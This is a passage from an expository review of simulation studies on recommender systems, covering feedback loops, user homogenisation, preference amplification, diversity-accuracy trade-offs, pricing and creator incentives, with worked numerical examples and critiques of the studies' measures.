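Chaney and colleagues simulated users who had made-up, fixed tastes, could judge most items for themselves, and never consumed anything twice. Later models drop one or more of these assumptions. Users still become more alike in many of these models, but how much depends heavily on the recommender and the catalogue, and each person's own consumption often becomes more varied. When recommendations can change people's tastes, consumption may narrow even if the system's estimates are accurate.

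### Starting from real ratings

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues started with about a million real MovieLens ratings by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, simulated every user choosing films from its list and rating them, and added those ratings to the data. They tested popularity ranking, Bayesian personalised ranking and a method based on similar users. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the recommendations covered less of the catalogue.

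The mix of genres in women's records also became more like men's. Men had supplied three quarters of the original ratings, so the recommendations reflected their tastes more than women's. As a result, women's records moved further from their original mix than men's did.

These users chose films only by their position on the list, so they had no tastes of their own that could lead them to reject a recommendation. Mansoury and colleagues point out that only the system's record of users' tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. The simulation therefore can't show whether anyone was worse off.

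Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, ran a similar test in 2026 with eight personalised recommenders, four datasets and 50 rounds of retraining. Users picked at random from a list of 30 items. Recommendations became more concentrated on a few items in almost every case. The clearest exception was a neural recommender on the smallest dataset, whose recommendations became steadily less concentrated. The pattern is therefore not limited to older recommenders, but this test also used simulated users with no tastes of their own.

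### Two years of purchases and plays

Barlacchi and colleagues used records of actual consumption, including repeat purchases and plays. Their Amazon data cover 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items, which appear to be product categories, such as coffee, rather than individual products. Their Last.fm data cover 366 listeners and 9,254 artists.

The researchers used six months of real data to set up each recommender, then simulated two years, retraining it every month. Simulated users were active on the same days as the real people and consumed the same number of items. For each item, a user followed the recommender with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently. The researchers set the adoption rate at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

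A user who followed the recommender picked from a list of 20 items, with higher-scoring items more likely. A user who chose independently picked from a set in which 40% of the items were popular with everyone, 40% were the user's own most frequent choices, and 20% were random items the user had never tried. The probability of choosing item i from this set was proportional to e^(V/τ), where

V = c_u + G_u · log(1 + s_i) + λ / (1 + s_i) + noise

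Here s_i is the item's total past consumption, G_u is the Gini coefficient of the user's own consumption, λ sets the size of the boost for rare items, and τ is higher for users who explore more. The user's average number of interactions, c_u, is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect the choice.

Barlacchi and colleagues call V a utility function, but it doesn't represent how much a given user likes a given item. A user's tastes enter the model only through the 40% of the set that comes from their own history. The model can therefore measure whether consumption narrows, but not how much value users lose when it does.

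The following table shows how the results after two years changed as the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity | Changed little; rose under some recommenders | Rose under all eight recommenders |
| Collective diversity | Generally fell | Changed little, with no steady trend |
| Average Jaccard index between users | More than doubled under three recommenders | Rose by at most about 15% |

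SpectralCF, a recommender that finds broad patterns in the network linking users to items, produced the largest fall in collective diversity that the study singles out. It raised the Gini coefficient for all Amazon purchases from 0.71 to 0.95. In a sample of items of varying popularity, sales of coffee, the most popular, were 36% higher at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while sales of every other item were lower, by as much as 86%.

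The diversity paradox, in which individual diversity rises while collective diversity falls, can happen because a recommender introduces people to things they wouldn't have chosen themselves, but introduces everyone to the same things. In the Amazon simulations, the rise in individual diversity was weak and the fall in collective diversity was strong, while on Last.fm the rise was strong and the fall weak.

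### Why some recommenders make users more alike

Much of the difference between recommenders may come from how much of the catalogue they use. Before the simulation began, Barlacchi and colleagues tested each one on held-out data and recorded its accuracy and its coverage, which is normally the share of items that it recommends to at least one person. These are the figures for Amazon:

| Recommender | Coverage | Accuracy (nDCG) | Effect of full adoption on user similarity |
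|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralCF | 2% | 0.20 | More than doubled |
| DCN-V2 | 4% | 0.17 | More than doubled |
| BPR (Bayesian personalised ranking) | 7% | 0.25 | More than doubled |
| NGCF | 39% | 0.23 | Weaker |
| NeuMF | 41% | 0.30 | Weaker |
| DeepFM | 56% | 0.11 | Weaker |
| ItemKNN | 61% | 0.12 | Weaker |
| SGL | 71% | 0.36 | Weaker |

The three recommenders with the lowest coverage had the strongest effects. Two per cent of 1,448 items is about 29, and if a thousand people make every purchase from so few items, their purchases will overlap. On Last.fm, DCN-V2 again had the lowest coverage, at 7%, and produced the largest increase in similarity. ItemKNN, which recommends items that tend to appear together in people's histories, covered 26% of the items there and made listeners slightly less alike.

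Accuracy does not explain the pattern. SGL was the most accurate recommender on Amazon and had the broadest coverage, but DeepFM also had broad coverage and was the least accurate. A platform might therefore be able to avoid the strongest homogenisation without giving up accuracy on held-out tests.

An earlier study by the same group, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found an even wider range of effects on Amazon data. Full adoption raised user similarity by 110% under LightGCN, which recommended only the 20 most popular items, and lowered it by 33% under NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in that study. The gains in individual diversity came from people who bought a moderate or large amount. Following recommendations made almost no difference for the tenth of users who bought least, perhaps because the system had too little data on them.

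### Narrowing without a recommender

Barlacchi and colleagues also followed users through the two years instead of looking only at the end, and they report that individual diversity fell steadily at all adoption rates. The simulated rates include zero, at which users never follow a recommendation, so the recommender can't be the only cause.

One cause may be how simulated users choose items on their own. Four fifths of the items they consider are popular or familiar, so past choices influence later ones even when nobody follows a recommendation.

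Another possible cause is that the measure uses the Gini coefficient of a user's consumption history, and that history grows every month. Suppose a listener always gives 70% of her plays to one artist, 20% to another and 10% to a third. If her first three plays happen to be one of each, her Gini coefficient is 0. After 100 plays, divided 70, 20 and 10, it is 0.4. She appears to have become less diverse only because more data have revealed her habits.

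Similarity between users can also rise as their histories get longer. If two people choose at random from 1,000 items, the Jaccard index of their choices rises from about 0.05 after 100 choices each to about 0.33 after 500. This could explain part of the rise in similarity on Amazon, which has a small catalogue. On Last.fm, where the catalogue is more than six times as large, similarity fell very slightly.

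Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gains in individual diversity from following recommendations are illusory, because diversity falls over time in every case. But a fall over time doesn't show what the recommender caused. Suppose the average Gini coefficients for individual users were:

| | At the start | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Users who never follow recommendations | 0.5 | 0.7 |
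| Users who always follow them | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Both groups' consumption becomes less diverse, but after two years, users who follow recommendations still consume more diversely than they would have otherwise. The Last.fm results follow the same pattern. Comparing different adoption rates at the same date is a better way to measure the recommender's effect, because users' own habits and growing histories affect both sides of the comparison.

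### Relying on recommendations

Zhang, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Consumption and Performance*, also varied how much simulated users relied on recommendations, but measured both the relevance and the diversity of the items users consumed. They describe a "performance paradox", in which relying on the system tends to make it less useful in the long run.

According to the summary by Holzleitner and colleagues, users who relied more on the system consumed more relevant items over time, but their consumption became less diverse and the system's accuracy improved more slowly. Accuracy probably improved more slowly because people who choose only from the system's suggestions provide little data about their taste for other items. Users could therefore benefit from following recommendations while making the data less useful for later ones.

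Relevance was highest when users combined personalised recommendations with lists of popular items. It improved substantially over time as good items rose to the top, which did not happen with popularity lists alone. Personalised recommendations may help people discover good items that few others have tried, and the popularity list can then spread them. A moderate amount of shared consumption may therefore be useful, because it carries information about quality.

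### Differences between users and variety within their consumption

Quality also matters in a simulation by Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, the three researchers who modelled temptation. Each item has a quality q and a genre g, which is a position on a line, and each user has a favourite position p. The user's utility from the item is

U = q − |p − g|

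Quality is the same for everyone, and the second term is the loss from a poor fit. Users have only a rough impression of an item's quality and genre, so they can learn from recommendations. Chaney and colleagues largely left this kind of learning out of their simulation.

Anwar and colleagues measure two kinds of diversity. Inter-user diversity is the variance, across users, of the average genre each one consumes. Intra-user diversity is the variance of genres within one user's consumption, averaged over all users. They define the filter bubble effect as the first divided by the second, and homogeneity as

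1 / √(inter-user diversity² + intra-user diversity²)

Suppose Ana and Ben each watch two films:

| | Ana's genres | Ben's genres | Inter-user diversity | Intra-user diversity | Filter bubble effect | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | −4, −2 | 2, 4 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Both move to the middle | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both watch the extremes | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0.04 |

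The filter bubble has disappeared in both of the later cases, but only in the last has either person's range widened. The last row also shows a weakness in the definition of homogeneity. Ana and Ben watch exactly the same genres, yet their homogeneity is lower than when they had nothing in common, so the two diversity measures are more informative separately.

The simulation had 1,000 users and ran for 100 rounds. Recommendations based on past consumption, including a personalised version, sharply reduced the differences between users but barely changed the average variety of what each user consumed. That average combines opposite effects. Compared with having no recommendations, people with mainstream tastes consumed a narrower range, while people with niche tastes consumed a wider range, but only because the system drew them away from what they liked and towards the mainstream.

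When the system instead showed users the true quality and genre of every item, each person consumed a narrower range of items than with no recommendations, and users' consumption became less alike. Better information let them find good items close to their own tastes. Narrower individual consumption can therefore be a sign of more accurate recommendations.

Anwar and colleagues also designed two new recommenders. The first favours items that are popular relative to others in the same genre. It increased the variety within each user's consumption. Users got better items but a poorer fit than with no recommendations, and their total utility was about the same as with ordinary recommendations based on past consumption. The second recommender promotes niche items. It increased both the variety within each user's consumption and the differences between users, but utility was no better than with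 no recommendations and clearly lower than with the recommenders that made people more alike. These results are averages, and users with niche tastes may have fared differently because they lost more in fit.

### When recommendations change what people like

In all of these simulations, what a user truly likes stays fixed or plays no part. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, instead model a user whose interest in an item changes each time the system shows it. If μ is the current interest, the user clicks with probability

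P = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

and the interest then becomes

μ + δ after a click, or μ − δ if the user doesn't click

When δ is positive, interest reinforces itself. At μ = 1 the user clicks 73% of the time, so increases outnumber decreases and μ tends to rise, which makes later clicks more likely. Below zero the same process runs in reverse. With δ = 0.01, two items develop roughly as follows:

| Times shown | Chance of a click on an item the user likes | Chance of a click on an item the user dislikes |
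|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 100 | 83% | 17% |
| 300 | 96% | 4% |

Jiang and colleagues call interest in an item strongly degenerate if it moves further and further from its starting point and never returns. They prove that this happens if the system keeps showing the item forever, no single change in interest exceeds some limit, and strong likes and dislikes both tend to grow by at least some fixed amount each time. They call interest weakly degenerate if it goes beyond every limit at some point but may come back. Interest can meet this second definition even if it stays near zero almost all the time and moves far away only extremely rarely.

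In a simpler version of the model, each showing changes interest from μ to (1 + k)μ + b. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially, except when it starts exactly at the balance point −b/k. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k however often the system shows the item. Whether interest keeps growing therefore depends on whether seeing something makes people want more of it or less. The model doesn't show which of these happens, and the answer probably differs between, say, a political cause and a pop song.

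In the study's simulations, δ ranges from −0.01 to 0.01. When δ is negative, a click makes the user less interested in the item. Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item diverges, but their theorem on strong degeneracy covers only items with positive δ. Interest in items with negative δ tends to return to zero.

They compared five recommenders that each showed five items at a time from a catalogue of 100. Four of them soon concentrated on the five items whose appeal grew fastest, and users' strongest interests narrowed to the same five. The fifth recommended items at random and avoided this narrowing. It still changed users' interests, but slowly. Interests changed fastest under the recommender that knew every item's δ and always showed the items with the highest values, which also maximised clicks in the long run.

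A system with perfect estimates of the user's current interests changed those interests the next fastest. Biased estimates therefore aren't necessary for narrowing, and accurate ones can speed it up. Adding a little random error to the estimates made interests change even faster, because the system then happened to recommend items with greater potential to become addictive. Larger errors slowed the change.

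A steady supply of new items was the most effective protection, because the system then doesn't have to keep showing the same ones. With UCB, which always tries new items first, interests almost stopped drifting further and further, even when the catalogue's growth slowed over time. Thompson sampling needed the catalogue to keep growing at a constant rate for the same effect. New items didn't help the two systems with perfect knowledge, because they kept showing the same few items.

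### Amplification in matrix factorisation

Jiang and colleagues model each item separately, so watching one thriller has no effect on interest in another. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem in a matrix factorisation system, where each response affects the scores of similar items.

The system gives item x a score s = u · x, where u is its vector for the user, and predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It recommends items at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(βs), so a higher β concentrates recommendations on the top scores. The true probability that the user likes the item is

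π(x) = σ(s) + γ · a · r(s), with r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

The sensitivity γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user's tastes shift. The factor a is 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. The shift has the same sign as the score, so users like items with positive scores more than the system predicts, and items with negative scores less.

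After each round the system corrects its vector. On average,

new u = u + η · Σ f(x) · [π(x) − σ(s)] · x

where f(x) is the probability of recommending item x and η is the learning rate. For example, take a single item with x = 1, a starting score of 0.5, γ = 0.5 and η = 1. The system predicts a 62% chance that the user likes the item, but the true chance is 79%. It raises the score to 0.67 and now predicts 66%, but the user's liking has also grown, to 83%. The system never catches up.

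Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the user's vector gets longer in every round if it does not start at zero and the items vary along every dimension that the system uses to describe taste. Almost any real catalogue meets the second condition. A longer vector generally means more extreme scores, with stronger likes and dislikes.

But the growth slows. At a score of 2 the system predicts an 88% chance, which is only half a percentage point from the truth. The study doesn't establish how fast the vector grows. It states that every non-zero score becomes more extreme when the items' features are uncorrelated, but the proof uses a step that is valid only if there are as many features as items, and real systems have far more items than features.

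In simulations that started from MovieLens and Yahoo data, the average predicted chance of liking an item moved towards 1 for items with positive scores and towards 0 for the rest. Recommendations concentrated on items similar to those the user had seemed to like at first. This happened faster with a higher β or more sensitive users, and more slowly when the learning rate was lowered over time. When the system learned from 30 individual responses per round instead of the average response, preferences still became more extreme, but the narrowing of recommendations was less clear and varied widely between runs.

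A more basic limitation is that the model defines the user's true taste by reference to the system's score. It therefore assumes that wrong estimates come true, because the user has no independent taste that could correct them. If the system wrongly gives comedies a score of −0.5 for Ben, it predicts a 38% chance that he will like one. The model then sets his true chance at 21%, however much he enjoyed comedies before. Some people may be this suggestible about some things, but the study doesn't measure how many.

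Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. They selected users for whom more than a quarter of recommended videos over a week probably contained borderline nudity. They multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the first group saw fewer of these videos, which the system had predicted they would want, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. But the experiment didn't test whether recommendations had changed anyone's tastes, since people who had never wanted the videos would have reacted in the same way.

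### What counts as utility when tastes move

Regret depends on a person's own tastes, so if recommendations change those tastes, the standard changes along with the consumption. Suppose a year of watching thrillers would change how much Ben values each kind of film:

| | Value of a comedy | Value of a thriller |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's tastes now | 8 | 6 |
| Ben's tastes after a year of thrillers | 5 | 9 |

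Each thriller brings a regret of 2 by his present tastes. By his later tastes, thrillers bring none and each comedy would bring a regret of 4. He would also have no regret if he watched comedies all year and his tastes stayed the same, so we can't use regret to tell which path was better for him. A system could even reduce regret to zero by teaching people to like whatever it shows them.

Adding up the value Ben gets at each moment favours thrillers, because 9 is more than 8, but only if the two numbers are on the same scale. They may not be, because his tastes differ between the two cases. This method would also favour any system that could make people very fond of something cheap to supply. Judging everything by Ben's original tastes avoids this problem, but it counts every acquired taste as a loss, including one for jazz or difficult novels that he is glad to have.

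We could also ask which tastes Ben would endorse on reflection, much as Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of a person's thoughtful side as the ones that matter. But recommendations may change his reflective views too, so his answer could depend on whether we ask him before or after the year of thrillers.

As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, interests are hidden, which also creates a practical difficulty. If Ben's log is full of thrillers, he may have come to prefer them, or the platform may rarely show him anything else. To tell the difference, the platform would have to put comedies back near the top of his list for a while and see whether he still chooses them.

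## When narrower consumption costs users and when it does not

Ben may also keep watching thrillers because he doesn't know how much he would enjoy anything else. People judge films they haven't seen by similar films they have seen, so their consumption can narrow even without a recommender. In that case, recommendations may broaden it. A narrow viewing history alone doesn't show that a user is losing out.

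### Staying with the familiar

Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, model users who learn what an item is worth to them only by consuming it. The value of item n to user i is

x_in = v_in + β · v_n

where v_n is the item's common value, v_in is the user's personal taste for it, and β sets how much the common part matters. Before trying an item, the user has an expected value for it and some uncertainty, measured by a variance. The items form a circle, and the values of two items d steps apart have a correlation of ρ^d. With ρ = 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 for neighbours and 0.25 for items two steps apart. Someone who has just seen *John Wick* therefore learns more about its sequel than about a romantic comedy.

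Users may also dislike risk. Each time, they choose the untried item with the highest value of

expected value − (γ/2) × variance

where γ is their risk aversion, which is 0 for someone who doesn't mind risk.

Aridor and colleagues illustrate this with four items. Say they are films, with films 1 and 3 next to film 0 on the circle and film 2 opposite it. At first the user expects each film to be worth 0, with a variance of 1. She watches film 0, and it turns out to be worth −0.5. She now expects less of the other three films, especially the two most like it, but she is also less uncertain about those two:

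| | Films 1 and 3 (similar) | Film 2 (different) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Variance | 0.75 | 0.9375 |
| Score if γ = 0 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Score if γ = 1 | −0.625 | −0.594 |
| Score if γ = 2 | −1 | −1.063 |

The scores are equal when her risk aversion, γ, is 4/3. Below that she tries film 2, and above it she watches another film like the one she disliked, because she has a better idea of what to expect. If film 0 had been worth +0.5, the similar films would have had a higher expected value and lower variance, so she would have stayed with them at any level of risk aversion.

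The full simulation had 100 populations of 100 users, who each consumed 20 of 200 items. It compared users without recommendations, users whose recommender combined each item's common value with their own beliefs, and users who knew what each item was worth to them.

| | No recommendations | Recommendations | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between one item and the next | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
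| Similarity between users (Jaccard index) | Lowest | Highest | Middle |
| Average value of items consumed | Lowest | Middle | Highest |

Without recommendations, users took smaller and smaller steps around the circle. This narrowing was stronger when similar items had more closely related values and when users were more risk-averse. When ρ was 0, so that an item's value gave no information about its neighbours' values, the three groups' consumption was equally varied.

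Recommendations made users' consumption more similar and also left users better off. Some of the added similarity was desirable, because users with full information also consumed more similar items than users without recommendations, who missed many items that nearly everyone would have liked. But recommendations made consumption more similar than full information did. The recommender had information about what people in general valued but not about each person's own tastes, so it recommended items from the same parts of the catalogue to everyone.

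Aridor and colleagues also checked whether users with more varied consumption were better off:

| | Users who don't mind risk | Very risk-averse users |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | More variety went with lower value | No clear relationship |
| Recommendations | No clear relationship | More variety went with higher value |
| Full information | No clear relationship | No clear relationship |

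The negative relationship arises because users who like an item choose similar ones next, while users who dislike it choose very different ones. A varied record can therefore reflect repeated disappointment. Recommendations reduce the uncertainty that keeps cautious users from trying unfamiliar items, so for these users variety is more likely to mean that they have found good ones.

These results do not show what happens when estimates are biased, because the recommender starts with the exact common value of every item. If it underestimated a good item, the coordination that helps users in this model would probably steer them all away from that item.

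The model also shows why an accurate recommendation may be worth nothing. A viewer who loved *John Wick* probably knows she would like the sequel. If she would have watched it anyway, recommending it adds no value, however well the system predicted her rating. Aridor and colleagues propose judging a recommendation by how much it improves the user's choice, which would require platforms to collect data on what users already believe.

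### Learning one's own tastes

People can also find it hard to learn their own tastes if they always consume things in the same combinations. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, model a consumer who notices how much she enjoys a bundle as a whole but has to work out what each part contributed. Her utility is

u = α + x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + x_nβ_n + ε

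where x₁ is the amount of the first good in the bundle, β₁ is its true value to her, α is a baseline that she knows, and ε is noise. She estimates the values by finding those that best fit all her past experiences.

Suppose a listener judges playlists only as a whole. A pop song is worth 6 to her and a jazz song 8, but she believes they are worth 7 and 5. She expects a playlist of three pop songs and one jazz song to be worth 3 × 7 + 5 = 26, and it is worth 3 × 6 + 8 = 26. Because the total matches her expectation, she has no reason to change her mind about either kind of music. She would quickly discover her mistake from a playlist of jazz alone, because each song would be worth 3 more than she expected.

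A platform that knew her mistakes could choose such a mix deliberately, but a platform can slow her learning even if it knows nothing about her tastes. Della Lena and colleagues prove that, among bundles of a given size, the one that slows learning most follows the main pattern in what she has already consumed together. They compare this bundle to popularity bias because it gives the most weight to goods that are already common and often combined with other common goods.

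One of their examples has four goods, which could be artists A, B, C and D. The listener has heard each of them once alone, and has also heard A with B, B with C, and C with D. The formulas imply the following reductions in her total uncertainty about the four artists after one more session of equal size:

| Next session | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| A mix that follows past combinations, with about 2.4 times as much B and C as A and D | 2% |
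| B alone | 10% |
| A alone | 13% |
| A mix that breaks past combinations, with more A and C than usual and less B and D | 23% |

The mix that follows past combinations mostly repeats what she already knows. Hearing A alone also teaches her about the other artists. If she enjoys A more than she expected, she gives A more of the credit for the session with B and lowers her opinion of B. That slightly raises her opinion of C. Over the long run, the fastest way to learn is to try each good separately and equally often.

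In this model, the errors are in the user's own estimates, which are noisy rather than biased because they are right on average over many possible histories. But a mistaken estimate can still harm the user while it lasts. Suppose a seller with no costs charges a listener whatever she thinks a song is worth. He sells her pop for 7, and she loses 1 because it is worth only 6 to her. If she knew her own tastes, he would sell her jazz for 8, so he would earn 1 more and she would break even.

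The model fits some products better than others. People usually hear songs one at a time and can judge each one, so a repetitive playlist may not confuse them much. The features of a single product may be harder to judge separately. For example, someone who has seen an actor only in romantic comedies can't easily tell whether she likes the actor or the genre. Della Lena and colleagues illustrate their method with 121 actors in 680 films, using box office earnings in place of utility, but they do not present this as a test of the model.

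### Why a mixed list can be worth more

Even if a platform and a user both know the user's tastes well, the platform may not know what the user wants tonight. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) shows that this uncertainty can make a varied list better than a list of the items with the highest individual scores, because people usually consume only the best one or two items.

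Suppose a viewer wants a romance on 70% of evenings and an action film on 30%. Any film of the right genre has a 50% chance of suiting her, and a film of the wrong genre never does. The platform can show four films, and she will watch one.

| Romances and action films on the list | Sum of the four films' chances | Chance that at least one film suits her |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 3 and 1 | 1.20 | 76% |
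| 2 and 2 | 1.00 | 75% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 | 61% |

If a romance has a 35% chance of suiting a viewer on a given evening and an action film has a 15% chance, a system that scores films one by one fills the list with romances. A fourth romance adds only about 4 percentage points to the chance that something on the list suits her, because it helps only on evenings when she wants a romance and the other three don't suit her. An action film in its place would add 15 points. Peng and colleagues argue that accuracy and diversity seem to conflict partly because standard accuracy measures don't account for how few of the recommended items a person can use.

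The best mix also depends on how much films of the same genre differ in value. For a very long list from which the viewer still watches only a few films, their results imply these proportions:

| Value of a film of the right genre | Best share of romances |
|---|---|
| Either nothing or a fixed amount | 50% |
| Anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 60% |
| Exponential distribution, with high values increasingly rare | 70% |
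| Heavy-tailed distribution (Pareto with exponent 2), with a few films worth far more than the rest | 84% |

When a few films are far better than all others, it makes sense to concentrate on the genre more likely to contain them. If that genre is romance, each extra romance has a real chance of being one of those films. Variety matters more when a few good romances are nearly as useful as a hundred.

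A genre may even deserve more space because its items are less likely to please. Peng and colleagues compare this to supermarkets, which give ice cream much more room than milk. Fewer customers want ice cream, but a customer who does may reject most of the flavours.

In this example, a narrow list makes the viewer worse off only if the platform overestimates how often she wants a romance. Suppose it wrongly believes that she wants one on 95% of evenings. It then shows four romances, and her chance of finding a suitable film is 66% instead of 76%. If the 95% were correct, the same list would give her an 89% chance, and replacing one of the romances with an action film would lower it to 86%.

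Peng and colleagues assume that viewers don't value variety for its own sake. If viewers tire of a genre, a mixed list would be even more valuable to them.

### Concentration and prices

On a subscription service, a better match usually makes the user clearly better off, because watching a different film costs nothing extra. In an online shop, sellers can respond to recommendations by changing their prices.

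In *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024) simulate shoppers choosing among similar products, such as travel guides to California. Without a recommender, shoppers inspect guides in random order, spending a little time on each, until they find one good enough. With a recommender, each shopper first sees the guide that a matrix factorisation model predicts will suit them best and then either buys it or starts searching.

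*Artificial Intelligence Algorithmic Recommendation and Competition* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2025) reports how a recommender changed the market before sellers adjusted their prices. The recommender learns from ratings for only about 1.2% of all pairs of shoppers and products. Consumer surplus is the value shoppers get from a product minus its price and the cost of searching.

| | Shoppers disagree about which products are best | Intermediate case | Shoppers agree |
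|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of sales | +100% | +215% | +153% |
| Consumer surplus | +1.2% | +2.7% | +5.8% |

The study measures concentration by adding up the squares of market shares, which gives 0.25 for four equal sellers and 1 for a single seller. Sales became far more concentrated, but shoppers were better off because they found more suitable products and spent less time searching.

In the simulation, prices rose by 7% to 15% when sellers could adjust them, with the largest increases where shoppers disagreed about which products were best. A shopper who gets a good recommendation is willing to pay more for the product and has less reason to look at its rivals. Suppose the recommender leads someone to a guide worth $20 to her instead of $19 and saves her 50 cents' worth of time. If the price rises from $10 to $11.50, the seller gets the whole $1.50 gain. The simulated price increases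 offset most of the gain from better matches, and where shoppers' tastes differed most, they could leave shoppers worse off than with no recommender. In *AI, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition*, Calvano (2026) still expects recommenders to increase consumer surplus under reasonable assumptions.

In this simulation, the feedback loop of training the recommender on choices it had influenced made sales only somewhat more concentrated. Most of the concentration appeared even when the recommender learned from ratings of random products.

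Calvano and colleagues report that more accurate estimates did not always help shoppers. As the recommender received more data, consumer surplus first rose because matches improved, then fell because higher prices outweighed the better matches. But making the platform recommend the same products to everyone would be worse for shoppers. Prices would fall, but match quality would fall by enough to reduce consumer surplus. Deliberately favouring one product also left shoppers worse off overall, even though its seller cut the price to keep shoppers whom the product didn't suit very well, and rival sellers cut theirs too.

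Prices also depend on what shoppers expect to find if they keep looking. In a model from *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (Li, Yu and Zhang, 2026), a platform that gives cheap products more exposure can cause every price to rise. The extra exposure may draw visits away from a more expensive product with better service. Shoppers then expect less from further searching and settle for what they have found, so sellers risk losing fewer customers when they raise prices.

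Favouring better products can have the opposite effect. Suppose a premium product costs $20 and a basic one $10, and each has half of all sales, so the average price paid is $15. A platform then recommends the premium product more often, competition lowers the prices to $19 and $9, and the premium product's share rises to 80%. The average price paid is now $17, although both products are cheaper. Li and colleagues prove that consumers can gain in a case like this, even though purchases are more concentrated and people spend more.

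### What creators make in response

Creators can adapt to a recommender by changing what they make. If they cater to the system's biased estimates of users' preferences, the bias can also change what content is available.

In *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, Wang, Xu and Li (2025) model a platform with two kinds of content, trend and niche. The platform estimates a user's taste for each kind from noisy responses to existing items. To limit the effect of the noise, it shrinks its estimates towards zero, more so for the kind with fewer items. With nine trend items and one niche item, moderate shrinkage multiplies the estimated taste for trend content by 9/10 and for niche content by 1/2. If a user's true tastes are 0.6 for trend and 0.8 for niche, the shrunken estimates are 0.54 and 0.40, so the platform wrongly concludes that the user prefers trend content.

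Wang and colleagues prove that creators competing for the user's attention will move to the platform's estimate of that user's tastes. Without noise, the user's utility from the top recommendation is then:

| User's true tastes (trend, niche) | Fixed content, accurate estimate | Fixed content, shrunken estimate | Creators adapt, accurate estimate | Creators adapt, shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
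| 0.8, 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.6, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

With fixed content, shrinkage does not harm the user who prefers trend content, because trend items still come first. If the data are noisy, it can even help by preventing a few misleading responses from putting niche items at the top. When creators adapt, the same shrinkage lowers the value both users get, because creators make content for the wrong mix of tastes. Both users are still better off than with fixed content, because creators in this model can make exactly what the platform asks for at no cost.

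How much bias a platform should accept in exchange for less noise depends on whether creators can adapt their content. In simulations with 400 users who preferred trend content, a shrinkage setting of 10 or more was best when content was fixed, while settings of 1 or less were best when ten creators could adapt. In simulations based on MovieLens and Amazon data, less shrinkage was also better when creators could adapt.

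The theory considers a single user, but real creators have to choose between audiences. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a platform with many sports fans and a few travel enthusiasts. Suppose there are 80 sports fans and 20 travel enthusiasts, and creators earn money for each viewer. If three creators all make sports videos, each has about 27 viewers and would have only 20 after switching to travel, so nobody switches. With five creators, each has 16 viewers, so one would gain by switching. When there are few creators, travel enthusiasts may therefore get nothing they like, even if the platform knows their tastes perfectly.

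Yao and colleagues prove that the total loss from competition among creators is limited if users see several options, their choices are somewhat random, and creators' pay depends on how much users enjoy the content instead of how many people see it. The limit slowly tightens as the list of options gets longer. But the proof assumes that the platform predicts relevance correctly, so it doesn't cover biased estimates.

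*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022) shows that creators may specialise in different kinds of content when users' tastes differ. This gives users more variety but can weaken competition between creators and let them make a profit.

Ranking can also lower the quality of content. In the model of *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), ranking by engagement can lead creators to make content that leaves users worse off than random recommendations would. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) finds that ranking purely by relevance gives creators no reason to put in effort, so quality collapses. A platform can partly prevent this by recommending only content above a minimum quality. Counting how many different items people consume would not reveal either problem.

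### When narrowing signals a loss

To tell whether narrow consumption makes a user worse off, we need to know what they would choose if they knew how much they would enjoy each item and could easily find it. Simulations differ on whether this would broaden people's consumption. In the model by Anwar and colleagues with genres along a line, accurate information made each user's consumption narrower, while in the model by Aridor and colleagues it made consumption broader. The results probably differ because users lack different information in the two models. In the first, they have a rough impression of every item, and their mistakes spread their choices over a wider range. In the second, they know least about items unlike those they have tried, so they keep choosing similar ones.

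Sticking to thrillers therefore makes Ben worse off if there is a comedy he would enjoy more and would choose if he knew about it. This is more likely if the system stopped showing him comedies after only a few tries, or fills his list with thrillers when it has little evidence of what he wants. It is less likely if he has tried plenty of comedies, or can easily find them through friends or search. If he gets tired of thrillers, he may lose out even when he would prefer each one, considered on its own, to the alternatives.

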